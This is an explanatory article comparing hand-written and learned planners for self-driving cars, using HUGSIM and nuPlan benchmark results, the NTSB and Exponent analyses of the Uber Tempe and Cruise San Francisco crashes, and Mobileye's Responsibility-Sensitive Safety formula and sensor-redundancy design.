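The sixteen textbook planners averaged 33.5, and seven scored below UniAD. Writing a planner by hand therefore brought little benefit in itself, and the choice of method mattered far more. Picking the best of sixteen also overstates its lead. If none were better than UniAD, and each gain had an independent standard error of 1.5 points, the best would still lead by about 2.6 points by chance. The actual lead was 9.7 points, and Look did not tune any planner on HUGSIM. However, the standard errors are probably too small, because many scenarios are variants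 of the same street.

The size of the gain depended on what the other cars did:

| Added car | Gain, with standard error | Best textbook planner | UniAD's planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 18.8 ± 4.2 | 45.4 | 26.6 |
| Oncoming | 17.8 ± 4.1 | 30.3 | 12.5 |
| Crossing | 15.1 ± 8.0 | 37.1 | 22.0 |
| Driving in the same direction | 10.8 ± 3.4 | 54.9 | 44.0 |
| Several types | 9.8 ± 5.4 | 30.9 | 21.1 |
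| None | 8.1 ± 3.0 | 67.4 | 59.3 |
| Steering at the vehicle | −1.0 ± 2.8 | 12.9 | 13.9 |

UniAD's planner hit the stationary car in 31 of 80 scenarios, and the textbook planner hit it in 13. Zhou and colleagues had already noticed that end-to-end models often detect a vehicle ahead but swerve only when they are very close to it. An imitation model learns from recordings of careful drivers, which contain few near-collisions, so as its errors compound, it soon reaches situations for which it has no examples. The textbook planner doesn't need such examples because its collision check works the same way in an unfamiliar position.

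That check fails when the forecast is wrong. UniAD's forecasts fail to predict that another car will turn towards the vehicle, so the textbook planner may choose a path straight into danger. The outcome then depends on timing. In the textbook planner's largest losses, UniAD's faster planner had already gone past when the attacking car arrived.

### Is the textbook planner just slower?

A planner can reduce collisions by driving slowly and covering less of the route. Most of the textbook planners did this. All sixteen collided less often per step than UniAD's planner, but only the best two also completed more of the route.

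The textbook planner pulled away more gently than UniAD's planner. Both started at 1 metre per second, and after one second the textbook planner had reached 2.2 metres per second and UniAD's 3.5. UniAD's planner also crashed within the first four seconds in 125 runs, compared with 70 for the textbook planner.

In Look, the textbook planner gained 4.0 points in the 133 scenarios where it was more than 1.5 metres per second slower over the first four seconds, and 14.6 points in the 110 where the speeds differed by less than 0.5 metres per second. If slow driving explained the improvement, the first group should have shown the larger gain. The groups contain different kinds of scenario, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of speed, but slow driving alone is unlikely to explain the improvement.

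### Planner faults and perception faults

UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of them, or 17 percent, the best textbook planner completed the route with the same perception network. (This group is separate from the 31 collisions with a standing car, though some runs may belong to both.) Look concludes that UniAD's planner caused these crashes, because the perception was good enough for another planner to complete the route.

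The argument is sound for the network as a whole. However, the two cars soon reach different positions, so their cameras record different images. The textbook planner may sometimes have succeeded because its car had a better view or arrived at a luckier moment, so UniAD's planner did not necessarily have enough information to avoid the crash when it made its mistake.

In another 131 runs, both planners hit a car. The perception system may have missed something, the forecast may have been wrong, both planners may have chosen badly, or the attacking car may have left no escape. In the remaining 20 runs, the textbook planner hit no car but did not finish the route.

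Look could have narrowed this down by giving the textbook planner the true positions of all the simulated cars. If it then completed a route on which it had crashed before, faulty perception probably caused the earlier crash. He leaves this test for future work. Bad planning may also account for many of the 131, so the 17 percent is not an estimate of how many crashes the planner caused.

### A newer learned model scores higher

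The best textbook planner outscored four of the five learned models that Wang and colleagues evaluated on the same scenarios. The exception was their own model, WA-JEPA, which scored 44.9 when each tier counts equally, as in Look, and 44.6 when each scenario counts equally, the weighting Wang and colleagues use. WA-JEPA learns to jointly predict how a scene will develop and how the car should move, and neither stage of its training used HUGSIM images.

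WA-JEPA scores higher in the easy and medium tiers, but the textbook planner leads in the hard tier, 34.8 to 30.6. The two systems differ in perception, so WA-JEPA's higher total does not show that it plans better. A textbook planner might score higher with better perception, but it needs a readable list of objects, and WA-JEPA represents the scene as strings of numbers.

Newer models do not always score higher. *Latent-WAM++* (2026) reports 30.1 on the same number of scenarios, with each scenario weighted equally. Look lists several higher scores from other versions of the simulator, including 54.7 for TerraTransfer++, the successor to the model that added vision to a self-play planner. He treats these scores as only indicative because the scenarios and scoring differ. TerraTransfer++ also used the end point of the recorded route as its goal.

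### The upset on nuPlan

Hand-written planners had embarrassed learned ones before, on a benchmark that takes perception out of the comparison. nuPlan contains 1,300 hours of recorded driving, from which it creates 15-second simulations. Each planner receives a detailed map and the exact positions and speeds of nearby road users. In non-reactive tests, the other vehicles replay their recorded movements. In reactive tests, they adjust their speed according to the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula from 2000:

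acceleration = *a* × [1 − (*v*/*v*₀)^*k* − (*d*/*s*)²]

Here *a* is the maximum acceleration, *v* the speed, *v*₀ the target speed, *s* the gap to the vehicle ahead and *d* the desired gap. The parameter *k* controls how early the vehicle eases off. On an empty road, the vehicle accelerates until it reaches *v*₀. It brakes when the gap shrinks below *d*.

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten et al., 2023) used this formula as a planner, and it beat every learned planner tested. On Val14, a set of 1,118 scenarios, the formula scored 77 out of 100 in reactive traffic, against 72 for the best learned planner.

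Their improved version, PDM-Closed, scored 92. It combines five target speeds with three positions in the lane to make fifteen proposals. It assumes everyone else will keep a constant velocity, simulates each proposal for four seconds, and picks the best-scoring one. If even that one would lead to a collision within two seconds, the car brakes hard.

A hybrid version won the 2023 nuPlan challenge against 24 other teams. Its learned component changed only the part of the plan more than two seconds ahead, which the simulator's controller does not use. This made the plans match human recordings more closely, but the hand-written rules alone determined how the simulated car drove.

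Closeness to human driving predicted performance poorly. Dauner and colleagues also trained a small network that ignored all other traffic. It got the best open-loop score, 86, but only 54 in reactive driving. Look found a milder mismatch on nuScenes, a dataset of recorded drives. His planner with the smallest average distance from the human path, 0.735 metres against UniAD's 0.947, gained only 2.8 points on HUGSIM.

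PDM-Closed's score of 92 may overstate how well it drives. It picks its path with a formula very similar to the one nuPlan uses for scoring. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) acknowledges that rule-based planners may also have an unfair advantage because the reactive traffic follows the same driver model as the planner. Replaying the human driver's path scored only 80 in reactive traffic, so the higher score does not mean that PDM-Closed drives better than a person. PDM-Closed also cannot change lanes.

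### Learned, hand-written and combined planners

Test14-hard is a set of nuPlan scenarios that researchers selected because PDM-Closed does badly on them. Look's preprint and Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026), in *Mosaic*, together give these scores in reactive traffic:

| Planner | Type | Val14 | Test14-hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 82.8 | 69.2 |
| Diffusion Planner with rule-based refinement | Combined | 92.9 | 82.0 |
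| Look's best planner on nuPlan | Hand-written | 90.4 | 79.3 |
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written | 92.1 | 75.2 |
| Gigaflow | Learned by self-play | 93.8 | Not given |

Look's abstract gives PDM-Closed a score of 76.1 on Test14-hard, but his table gives 75.2. Both scores produce the same ranking. His planner's lead over PDM-Closed on Test14-hard partly reflects how researchers chose the scenarios, and PDM-Closed is ahead on Val14.

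On Test14-hard, adding rules to the Diffusion Planner raised its score by 12.8 points, putting it 2.7 points above Look's hand-written planner. On Val14, however, the learned planner Gigaflow outscored both hand-written planners and the Diffusion Planner with rules, which makes it harder to claim that rules are better in general. Gigaflow trained through self-play, so its training included the consequences of its own mistakes. The weakness of learned planners in these tests may therefore come more from imitation than from learning.

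Le Large and colleagues built Mosaic by combining PDM-Closed with FlowDrive, a learned planner that already had some rule-based processing. At each step, both planners propose a path. Mosaic rejects any path it predicts will cause a collision within two seconds, scores the others, and picks the best. If it rejects both, the car brakes hard. Mosaic scored 94.2 on Val14.

Mosaic's advantage was larger on interPlan, a set of 80 unusual scenarios, where it scored 54.1. FlowDrive alone scored 44.1 and PDM-Closed alone scored 42.7. In ten scenarios where crashed cars blocked the way, each planner scored 0 alone, but Mosaic, which combines them, scored 29.8. Switching between the two step by step evidently let the car make progress that neither could sustain alone.

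But the second planner did not reduce collisions. On Val14, Mosaic caused 16 collisions with the check and 40 without it. FlowDrive alone caused 15 with the same check, and PDM-Closed caused 17. The check reduced collisions, and having two planners made it easier to find a path that passed. A guard can apply such a check to a single learned planner.

### What this means for cars on the road

Some of the textbook planner's advantage on HUGSIM may come from the scoring. HUGSIM does not penalise driving in the oncoming lane, so a planner can use that lane to pass a stopped car without losing points. nuPlan does penalise it, and the combination that won on HUGSIM scored only 72.9 on nuPlan's Test14-hard. Look attributes the weaker nuPlan results of such path searches to their tendency to cut corners through the oncoming lane. Rerunning HUGSIM with a penalty for this would show how much of the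 9.7-point advantage remains.

The tests also leave out much of what makes streets difficult. HUGSIM adds only cars, so the tests don't measure how a planner responds to a person stepping out from behind a van. Its images lose quality very close to objects, where a planner has the least room for error. For scenes from two of the four source datasets, UniAD received images from three cameras although it had trained with six. Such unfamiliar inputs could have different effects on a learned planner that reads internal features and on one that reads a list of objects.

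UniAD is also a weak stand-in for a production system. It dates from 2023 and learned from nuScenes, which has less than six hours of driving (1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each). Waymo and Tesla train on far more driving, and Waymo also trains in closed-loop simulation, which targets the weakness that HUGSIM exposes. Look tested the perception of only one model, and he ran all the tests of his planners himself. His result is good evidence that UniAD's planner fails to use some of the information its perception provides, but it doesn't show that Waymo or Tesla would have fewer crashes with a hand-written planner. A score of 41.8 out of 100 would be unacceptable on a public road.

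For those companies, the method is more useful than the scores. A developer whose perception system produces a readable list of objects can run a textbook planner on that list and look for scenes where the simple planner succeeds and the learned one crashes. Those scenes point to planning faults that better sensors would not fix, similar to the one that led Waymo's car to drive on after it detected flood water. Waymo could already do this, but the developers of a pure end-to-end model would first have to train it to output such a list.

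## Uber and Cruise: two crashes in which fixed rules played a part

Hand-written rules can also contribute to a crash. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was crossing the road in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi ran over a woman in San Francisco and then dragged her along the street. Uber changed its software within the year and Cruise has since closed, but investigators published enough detail to distinguish the trained parts of each system from the rules its developers wrote by hand.

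### The last six seconds in Tempe

Uber's car was a modified Volvo XC90 with a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. On the night of 18 March 2018, it was driving itself at about 44 mph along a mapped test route, with one operator behind the wheel. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from the left, at a point with no crosswalk.

The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away, according to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). With half a second of delay and braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car could have stopped in about 125 feet. Instead, its software kept changing what it classified her as and where it expected her to go:

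| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Stationary or along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
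| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and from a goal that depended on its class. A vehicle's goal, for example, was usually to follow its lane. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the previous positions and treated the woman as a new object. Unknown objects had no goal, so the software predicted that they would stay where they were. Although she was walking steadily across the road, the software did not predict that she would be fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before the crash.

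One and a half seconds before impact, the car planned to steer around her on the right, the direction she was walking. That plan was no longer possible 0.3 seconds later, and the software determined that a collision was imminent.

Uber defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second squared each second. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second so that it could check for a false alarm or the operator could take over. It did not alert the operator when that second began. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision when the second ended, the car sounded an alert and slowed gradually, rather than braking hard to reduce the force of the impact. In Tempe, the second ended 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

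### Which faults were learned and which were written

The investigators did not sort the faults by origin, but their description makes most of them easy to place.

| Fault | Origin | Uber's change after the crash |
|---|---|---|
| The software never classified her as a pedestrian | Probably learned | Newer software classified her correctly in a simulation |
| It discarded her previous positions when her class changed | Written | It keeps them |
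| It gave no pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk | Written | It includes that goal |
| It suppressed emergency braking for a second | Written | It brakes without the delay |
| It did not brake hard merely to soften a collision | Written | It does |

Developers normally train software to classify objects. But at one point the NTSB links the software's failure to classify the pedestrian to the absence of a crosswalk, so a written assumption may have played a part there too. A rule for pedestrians outside crosswalks would not have been enough by itself, because the software would have had to classify her as a pedestrian to apply it. Keeping her previous positions would have helped however the software classified her.

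The one-second delay accounts for only part of the impact speed. Uber also limited how fast braking could build up, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to go from no braking to the maximum permitted. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking immediately, 1.2 seconds before impact, would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph. After the crash, Uber quadrupled the limit. With the new limit and no delay, the car would have hit her at about 22 mph. Avoiding the collision would have required a better prediction or stronger brakes.

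Uber had trained its operators on a closed course to watch for people crossing away from crosswalks, as she was, and operators said they met them routinely. The fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. Such crossings were therefore not rare, unlike many of the cases missing from training data, yet nobody had written them into the software's goals.

The Volvo's own automatic emergency braking might have prevented the crash. It was a simple backup, a fixed safety function of the kind that Bloomfield and Rushby want beneath a learned system. Uber's software switched it off whenever the car drove itself, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritise competing commands. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. In 17, its system slowed the car enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it reduced the impact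 speed to below 10 mph. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, but in a track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, a standard XC90 also avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed substantially before hitting it. Uber later moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on which braking command should take priority.

### The operator and the company

The suppression rule relied on an attentive person being ready to brake. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again one second before it. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond, and names her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

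The investigators also blame Uber for making this failure more likely. People are poor at monitoring automation that rarely fails, and they become less watchful as it improves. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one about five months earlier, its supervisors rarely reviewed video from the cameras facing the operators, and it had no safety division. The investigators list two further contributing factors, the woman's decision to cross, which drugs may have impaired, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

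Uber resumed road tests in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, with two people in each car and a top speed of 25 mph. It had changed the rules, the supervision and the operational design domain (ODD) at the same time.

### A second impact in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi was waiting at a red light beside a human-driven Nissan. When the light turned green, both moved off. A woman then entered the crosswalk on the far side of the junction against her signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at almost 22 mph and threw her in front of the robotaxi.

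Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, reconstructed what followed in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. The robotaxi began to brake a quarter of a second before it hit the woman at 18.6 mph. Its left front wheel ran over her, and the car stopped with her underneath, 1.8 seconds after first contact. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again. It dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph, and stopped only because the wheels were turning at inconsistent speeds as her body resisted the car's movement.

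Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. It also doubted that the robotaxi could have avoided her even by reacting when the Nissan hit her. That is hard to reconcile with Exponent's calculation that braking 0.78 seconds before contact would have been enough, because the Nissan hit her 2.1 seconds before the robotaxi would have needed to brake.

In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) is more critical of the robotaxi's earlier driving. While the woman was crossing its lane, the robotaxi accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because a learned model predicted that she would be gone before it arrived. She did leave the lane in time, but the extra speed left less time to respond when she came back. Koopman argues that accelerating conflicted with California law, which requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or take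 other action as necessary for the pedestrian's safety. At 1.9 seconds before the Nissan hit the woman, the software had also predicted paths for them that were consistent with a collision, but it did not consider collisions between other road users.

### How a safe response did harm

The car set off again because of a fixed rule. After some collisions, its software made an emergency stop and kept the car where it was. After a side collision, the software moved the car to the outermost lane before stopping, to get it out of the way of traffic. Engineers call the intended end state a "minimal risk condition", although the industry standard that defines the term requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash.

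The woman was low on the ground and close to the car, whose body blocked much of the lidar's view of her. The software got her position wrong and so classified the crash as a side impact, which triggered a pullover. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, so even the rule for side impacts should have let it stay where it was, but its map mislabelled the edge of the lane.

Misclassifying the pedestrian did not affect this choice, because Cruise's rule gave the same response after a collision with any object that was not a vehicle, including a pedestrian. The rule did depend on where she was, however, and the software got that wrong. In Tempe, a rule that likewise did not depend on classification could have kept the woman's previous positions.

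Koopman notes that Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so the car followed its instructions as designed. The pedestrian's legs were visible to a side camera throughout. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them, so more cameras would not have fixed the problem.

Exponent wrote the report for Cruise, and the published version has many redactions. Koopman advises readers to assume that it shows the company in the most favourable light. That makes its account of the pull-over more credible, since the account does not flatter Cruise.

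### A rule needs a correct precondition

A rule has the form "if *C*, do *A*". A car can test only its own estimate of *C*, so it can follow the rule exactly while that estimate is wrong. Cruise's car, for example, pulled over after wrongly classifying a collision as a side impact. A rule can also fail when the estimate is right, if its writers did not foresee the circumstances. Uber's software correctly determined that a collision was imminent, but then waited for an operator who was not watching.

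How accurate the estimate must be depends on the cost of an error. Let *p* be the probability that a person is trapped under the car when the software reports a side collision, *h* the harm of driving on if so, and *k* the expected harm of staying in the lane. Pulling over is the better choice only if:

*p* × *h* < *k*

If dragging somebody is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes, *p* must be below one in 10,000. Cruise could not have measured a probability that small from its own crashes. NHTSA had found only five collisions between Cruise's cars and pedestrians when it closed its investigation (*ODI Resume*, 2025). Rare events are therefore a problem for people who write rules as well as for people who train models.

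Waiting avoids much of this problem. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already moving. Koopman recommends that after any detected collision, the car wait briefly for remote staff and not move until it has established where everyone nearby is, including underneath it. This rule has a much simpler precondition, because it applies whenever the car detects that it has hit something. However, a stationary car can block an ambulance or get hit from behind, and Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking streets may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars move.

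A rule against accelerating towards a person in the car's own lane would have been even easier to apply, because the robotaxi was tracking the woman correctly at that point. The fault here was relying on a learned prediction without such a rule to limit it, so the San Francisco crash is also an argument for the constrained route.

### Can engineers trace the fault and correct it?

Supporters of the constrained route can reply that faults in written rules can at least be traced. Engineers can find the line of code or requirement that produced the wrong action, change it, and check that the change works. If they retrain a network instead, they cannot be as sure that the fault is gone or that no new one has appeared.

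The Tempe crash supports much of this. Uber could change each faulty rule separately, and the reason for each change is easy to follow. When Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, the car classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time. But that version also had better classification, so the simulation does not show that the rule changes alone would have saved her. Uber also already knew about the crash when it ran the simulation.

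Correcting a rule can also bring back the problem it was meant to solve. Uber had suppressed braking because false alarms could make the car brake violently and needlessly. It told investigators that false alarms had not increased since it removed the delay, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, so this is limited evidence about a car travelling at 45 mph, when braking for a false alarm is more dangerous.

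The San Francisco crash was diagnosed quickly. Five weeks after it, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they behaved after a collision. According to NHTSA, Cruise said the updated car would have remained stationary on 2 October. Exponent could trace the error from the wrong position estimate to the wrong collision type and then to the pull-over because the software recorded each step. Such tracing relies on readable intermediate outputs, which a system with learned components can also produce, as Waymo's does.

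The recall dealt only with what Cruise's cars did after a collision, although NHTSA had opened its investigation to find out whether they were cautious enough around pedestrians. The recall did not address the learned prediction that led the car to accelerate towards the crosswalk. Correcting one lane label would also leave any other errors in the map, and Koopman argues that a car must be able to cope with such errors because they are inevitable.

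Cruise never had to show that its correction worked in regular service. California had suspended its driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise acknowledges that one reason the state gave was that the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the day after the crash. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, citing the recall and the fact that none of Cruise's driving software remained on public roads.

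Traceability also cannot help prevent a first crash unless engineers look for the fault beforehand. Before the crash, Uber's engineers could have seen in their software that it discarded an object's history each time it reclassified the object, and they could have tested how this affected its response to a person walking across the road. The investigators found that Uber had no adequate procedure for assessing such risks.

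## Mobileye: separate sensing channels and a fixed safety formula

Cruise's robotaxi followed its rule exactly, but it had wrongly estimated where the woman was. Mobileye, a Jerusalem company that supplies driver-assistance chips and software to carmakers, has designed its self-driving system, Mobileye Drive, around both the rule and the estimate. A fixed formula sets the distance the car must keep from other road users, and separate sensing channels supply the positions and speeds that the formula needs. The system still contains many trained models.

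### The case against a single model

Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, and Shai Shalev-Shwartz, its chief technology officer, object to end-to-end models on statistical grounds. In *Autonomous decisions* (2024), they divide a learned system's error into bias and variance. Bias is the error that remains however much data the developers collect, because the kind of model they chose cannot represent everything that matters. Variance is the error from fitting the particular examples in the training data, and it shrinks as the data grow. Restricting the model usually lowers the variance and raises the bias.

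Mobileye restricts its system by making perception produce a "sensing state", a readable description of road users, lanes and obstacles that the planner works from. If a pedestrian's feet are visible under a parked van but the sensing state has no entry for feet, the planner cannot use them. More data does not remove this bias. An end-to-end model can use the feet, but it has to learn that they matter from driving examples, few of which contain them.

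Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz give a target of 10 million hours of driving between critical interventions. They compare this with about 10 hours for an early 2024 version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, based on data reported by Tesla owners. The Tesla figure is out of date, but their main argument is about the last tenfold improvement.

Suppose a million cars each drive for an hour a day and fail only in 1,000 rare situations, each of which a car meets once in a billion hours. The fleet then has one failure a day. To get from one failure per million hours to one per 10 million, the developers must fix about 900 of the 1,000 situations, which Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz estimate would take around three years.

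Under their assumptions, it would take about twice as long, because failures become less frequent as the developers fix them. When only 200 situations remain, the fleet meets one every five days. The wait is 1,000 × (1/1,000 + 1/999 + ... + 1/101) days, or a little over six years. A fleet ten times as large would need less than eight months, so the argument is weaker against a company with a very large fleet. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz also acknowledge that nobody knows the true distribution of rare failures.

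Another objection, which Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz raise in their slide presentation *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, is that a model trained to predict what people do will reproduce common mistakes rather than rare correct behaviour. Most drivers slow down at a stop sign without stopping completely, so the model learns to do the same. Tesla had to remove such rolling stops from its training data. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz conclude that end-to-end developers still write rules by hand, but in the software that selects the data, where bugs may be harder to find. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for rolling stops would avoid much of this problem.

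The two approaches are closer in practice than they appear in the argument, because developers can train an end-to-end model to output a sensing state as well as driving commands. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz explain that this helps because a car sees a tractor at the roadside far more often than directly ahead. A model that has to report every vehicle in view can learn to recognise tractors from the roadside examples, before one affects its driving.

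They also concede that an end-to-end model has some bias, because it must fit on the car's computer. They cite Waymo as evidence that an engineered system's bias can be small enough for safe driving. In 2024 they wrote that relying on more data alone had no comparable precedent. Tesla has since started a driverless service, but its 3.11 million driverless miles come to only about 150,000 hours at 20 mph.

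### Compound AI at Mobileye and General Motors

Mobileye calls its alternative "compound AI", a system of several specialised models and hand-written components joined by defined interfaces. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz compare it to a chatbot that runs a short program to multiply two large numbers instead of predicting the answer from examples. Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) applies the same reasoning to driving. Separate models handle sensing and planning, several kinds of sensor back each other up, and the safety formula encodes principles the system doesn't need to learn.

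General Motors adopted the term in March 2026. In *Compound AI*, Agarwal (2026), GM's director of onboard autonomy, argues that guardrails make an end-to-end model safer but don't let engineers inspect how it reaches its decisions. GM therefore trains its system to produce a map and tracks of other road users, both of which engineers can read. The component that generates the car's path uses these outputs, and guardrails check the path against physics, the drivable space and safety margins. Developers also use the outputs during training to reward progress and penalise collisions.

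Supporters of end-to-end models reply that fixed interfaces discard information. This is true as a matter of logic. If software computes a description *z* from the sensor data *x*, a planner with access to *x* could always compute *z* itself, so the best possible planner that uses only *z* cannot beat the best possible planner that uses *x*.

GM avoids the bottleneck by passing the planner the network's embeddings along with the readable outputs. The embeddings may preserve a cue such as the feet under the van, but engineers cannot read them and so can explain only part of the planner's reasoning. Mobileye's slides describe a different remedy, an extra output that produces control commands directly from the images. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz consider this acceptable only as a redundant component, because they expect it to fail relatively often.

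How much the lost information matters has to be tested. Look's best textbook planners worked from a list of objects and still outscored UniAD's learned planner, so lost information was evidently not the main limit for that older model. Agarwal's post explains GM's reasoning but gives no test results for its design, so it doesn't show that the design is safer.

### A formula for a safe gap

Mobileye's formula is part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) set out in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They wanted a property that engineers could prove, because they considered road testing too slow and simulation unreliable. A simulator that accurately predicts one planner's accident rate may still be wrong about the next planner's, because it may not model the confusion of human drivers when the new planner occasionally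 does something odd.

RSS is a mathematical interpretation of the legal duty to take reasonable care. It cannot promise that a car will never be in a collision, because a car surrounded by traffic on a motorway has no way to stop the others from hitting it. It aims instead to ensure that the car never causes a collision and can compensate for reasonable mistakes by others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues begin with five rules:

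- Do not hit anyone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Do not take the right of way when others fail to give it.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- Avoid a collision if you can do so without causing another.

For the rule about hitting someone from behind, the minimum safe gap between a car and the one ahead is:

*d* = *vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)²/2*b* − *u*²/2*B*

Here *v* is the rear car's speed and *u* is the front car's. The response time *t* is how long the rear car takes to begin braking, and *a* is its maximum acceleration during that time. After that, it brakes at a rate of at least *b*, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most *B*. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero. When *a* and *u* are both zero, the formula reduces to the ordinary stopping distance.

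Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, about 45 mph. The response time is 1 second, the acceleration limit is 2 metres per second squared, and the braking rates are 4 for the rear car and 8 for the front car. During the response time, the rear car covers 21 metres and reaches 22 metres per second. It then needs 22²/8, or 60.5 metres, to stop. The front car stops in 20²/16, or 25 metres. The minimum gap is 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

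The formula accounts only for where the two cars stop, so the proof must also show that they don't collide before then. After the cars' speeds become equal, the front car is the slower one because it brakes harder, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the beginning or at the end.

RSS also specifies what the rear car must do when the gap becomes too small. It may accelerate by no more than *a* during the response time, and must then brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. A stopped car must not set off while the gap is unsafe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that the car ahead does not reverse or brake harder than *B*. They show that if the rear car always follows these rules, each safe moment leads either to another safe moment or to a safe stop, so by induction it never hits the car ahead.

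When many vehicles are nearby, the software calculates a separate limit on the car's acceleration for each one and applies the strictest. This works because RSS never requires a car to speed up to avoid a vehicle behind it. If it did, the car could receive contradictory instructions when the vehicle ahead braked.

### Who chooses the numbers

The proof holds only if the assumed braking rates are right, and the safe gap depends heavily on them. With the other values unchanged, the formula gives:

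| Rear car's braking (m/s²) | Front car's braking (m/s²) | Minimum gap (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 26.3 |
| 6 | 8 | 36.3 |
| 4 | 8 | 56.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 117.0 |
| 4 | 4 | 31.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 61.5 |
| 4 | Unlimited | 81.5 |

If the front car brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of the assumed 8, a gap of 56.5 metres is 5 metres too short. In the worst case, the rear car hits it at about 14 mph. Assuming stronger braking would prevent this, but the longer gaps would reduce traffic flow. A lane of 5-metre cars travelling at 20 metres per second carries about 1,170 vehicles an hour with gaps of 56.5 metres, and about 2,300 with gaps of 26.3 metres. Human drivers would also keep moving into the longer gaps.

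Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set the values, because those values determine what road users may assume about each other. They would allow different values for wet or icy roads, and for automated cars that respond faster than people do. Halving the response time in the original example reduces the gap from 56.5 to 40.4 metres.

Without such regulation, the developer must decide, and two companies could both use RSS and keep very different distances. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) require a system to fail no more often than human drivers do and to eliminate unreasonable risk. They want each developer to disclose where it draws the line between reasonable and unreasonable risk. Disclosure lets outsiders criticise the choice, but leaves it with a company with a commercial interest in keeping its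 cars moving.

### What RSS cannot detect

RSS takes the positions and speeds of other road users as given. If perception misses a stopped lorry, the software has no distance to check. Smaller errors can make the calculated gap too short. In the example, if the car ahead is travelling at 15 metres per second but the software estimates 20, the formula gives a gap of 56.5 metres instead of the correct 67.4.

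A rule that a stopped car must not move while someone is too close would have kept Cruise's robotaxi still, but only if its software had located the woman correctly. RSS also cannot interpret a scene. It could help a Waymo car avoid the workers in a closed lane, but it would not help the car recognize that the lane was closed.

A guard based on RSS also makes driving uncomfortable. In simulations of several guard designs, *The Safety Shell* (2023) found that RSS had to brake at 8 metres per second squared, close to the limit on a dry road. It also failed to keep the car in service in every test where an object stayed ahead of it. A design with three separate channels usually braked more gently, because it could choose another path instead of only slowing down.

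### Fusing early or keeping the sensors separate

Better input for RSS requires better perception, and developers disagree about how to combine sensors. In early fusion, which Waymo and GM use, one network learns to combine the data from all the sensors. In December 2020, Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* announced two completely separate self-driving systems, one using cameras and the other using radar and lidar. Engineers can test each system by driving a car without the other's sensors.

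Early fusion can detect things that separate channels would miss. Suppose the odds that a person is ahead are 1 to 10. A faint shape in the camera image is five times as likely if somebody is there, and so is a faint radar echo. Either clue alone raises the probability to only 33 percent. If the clues are independent, together they raise it to 71 percent. Two separate channels that each report a person only when the probability exceeds 50 percent would both report that nobody is there.

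Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz argue in their slides that a jointly trained network may never learn to use all its sensors properly, a problem known as shortcut learning. They illustrate it with a simple mathematical model. Radar and lidar each give the wrong answer with a small probability ε. The camera is just as accurate, but the network must combine several inputs in a complicated way to extract the camera's answer.

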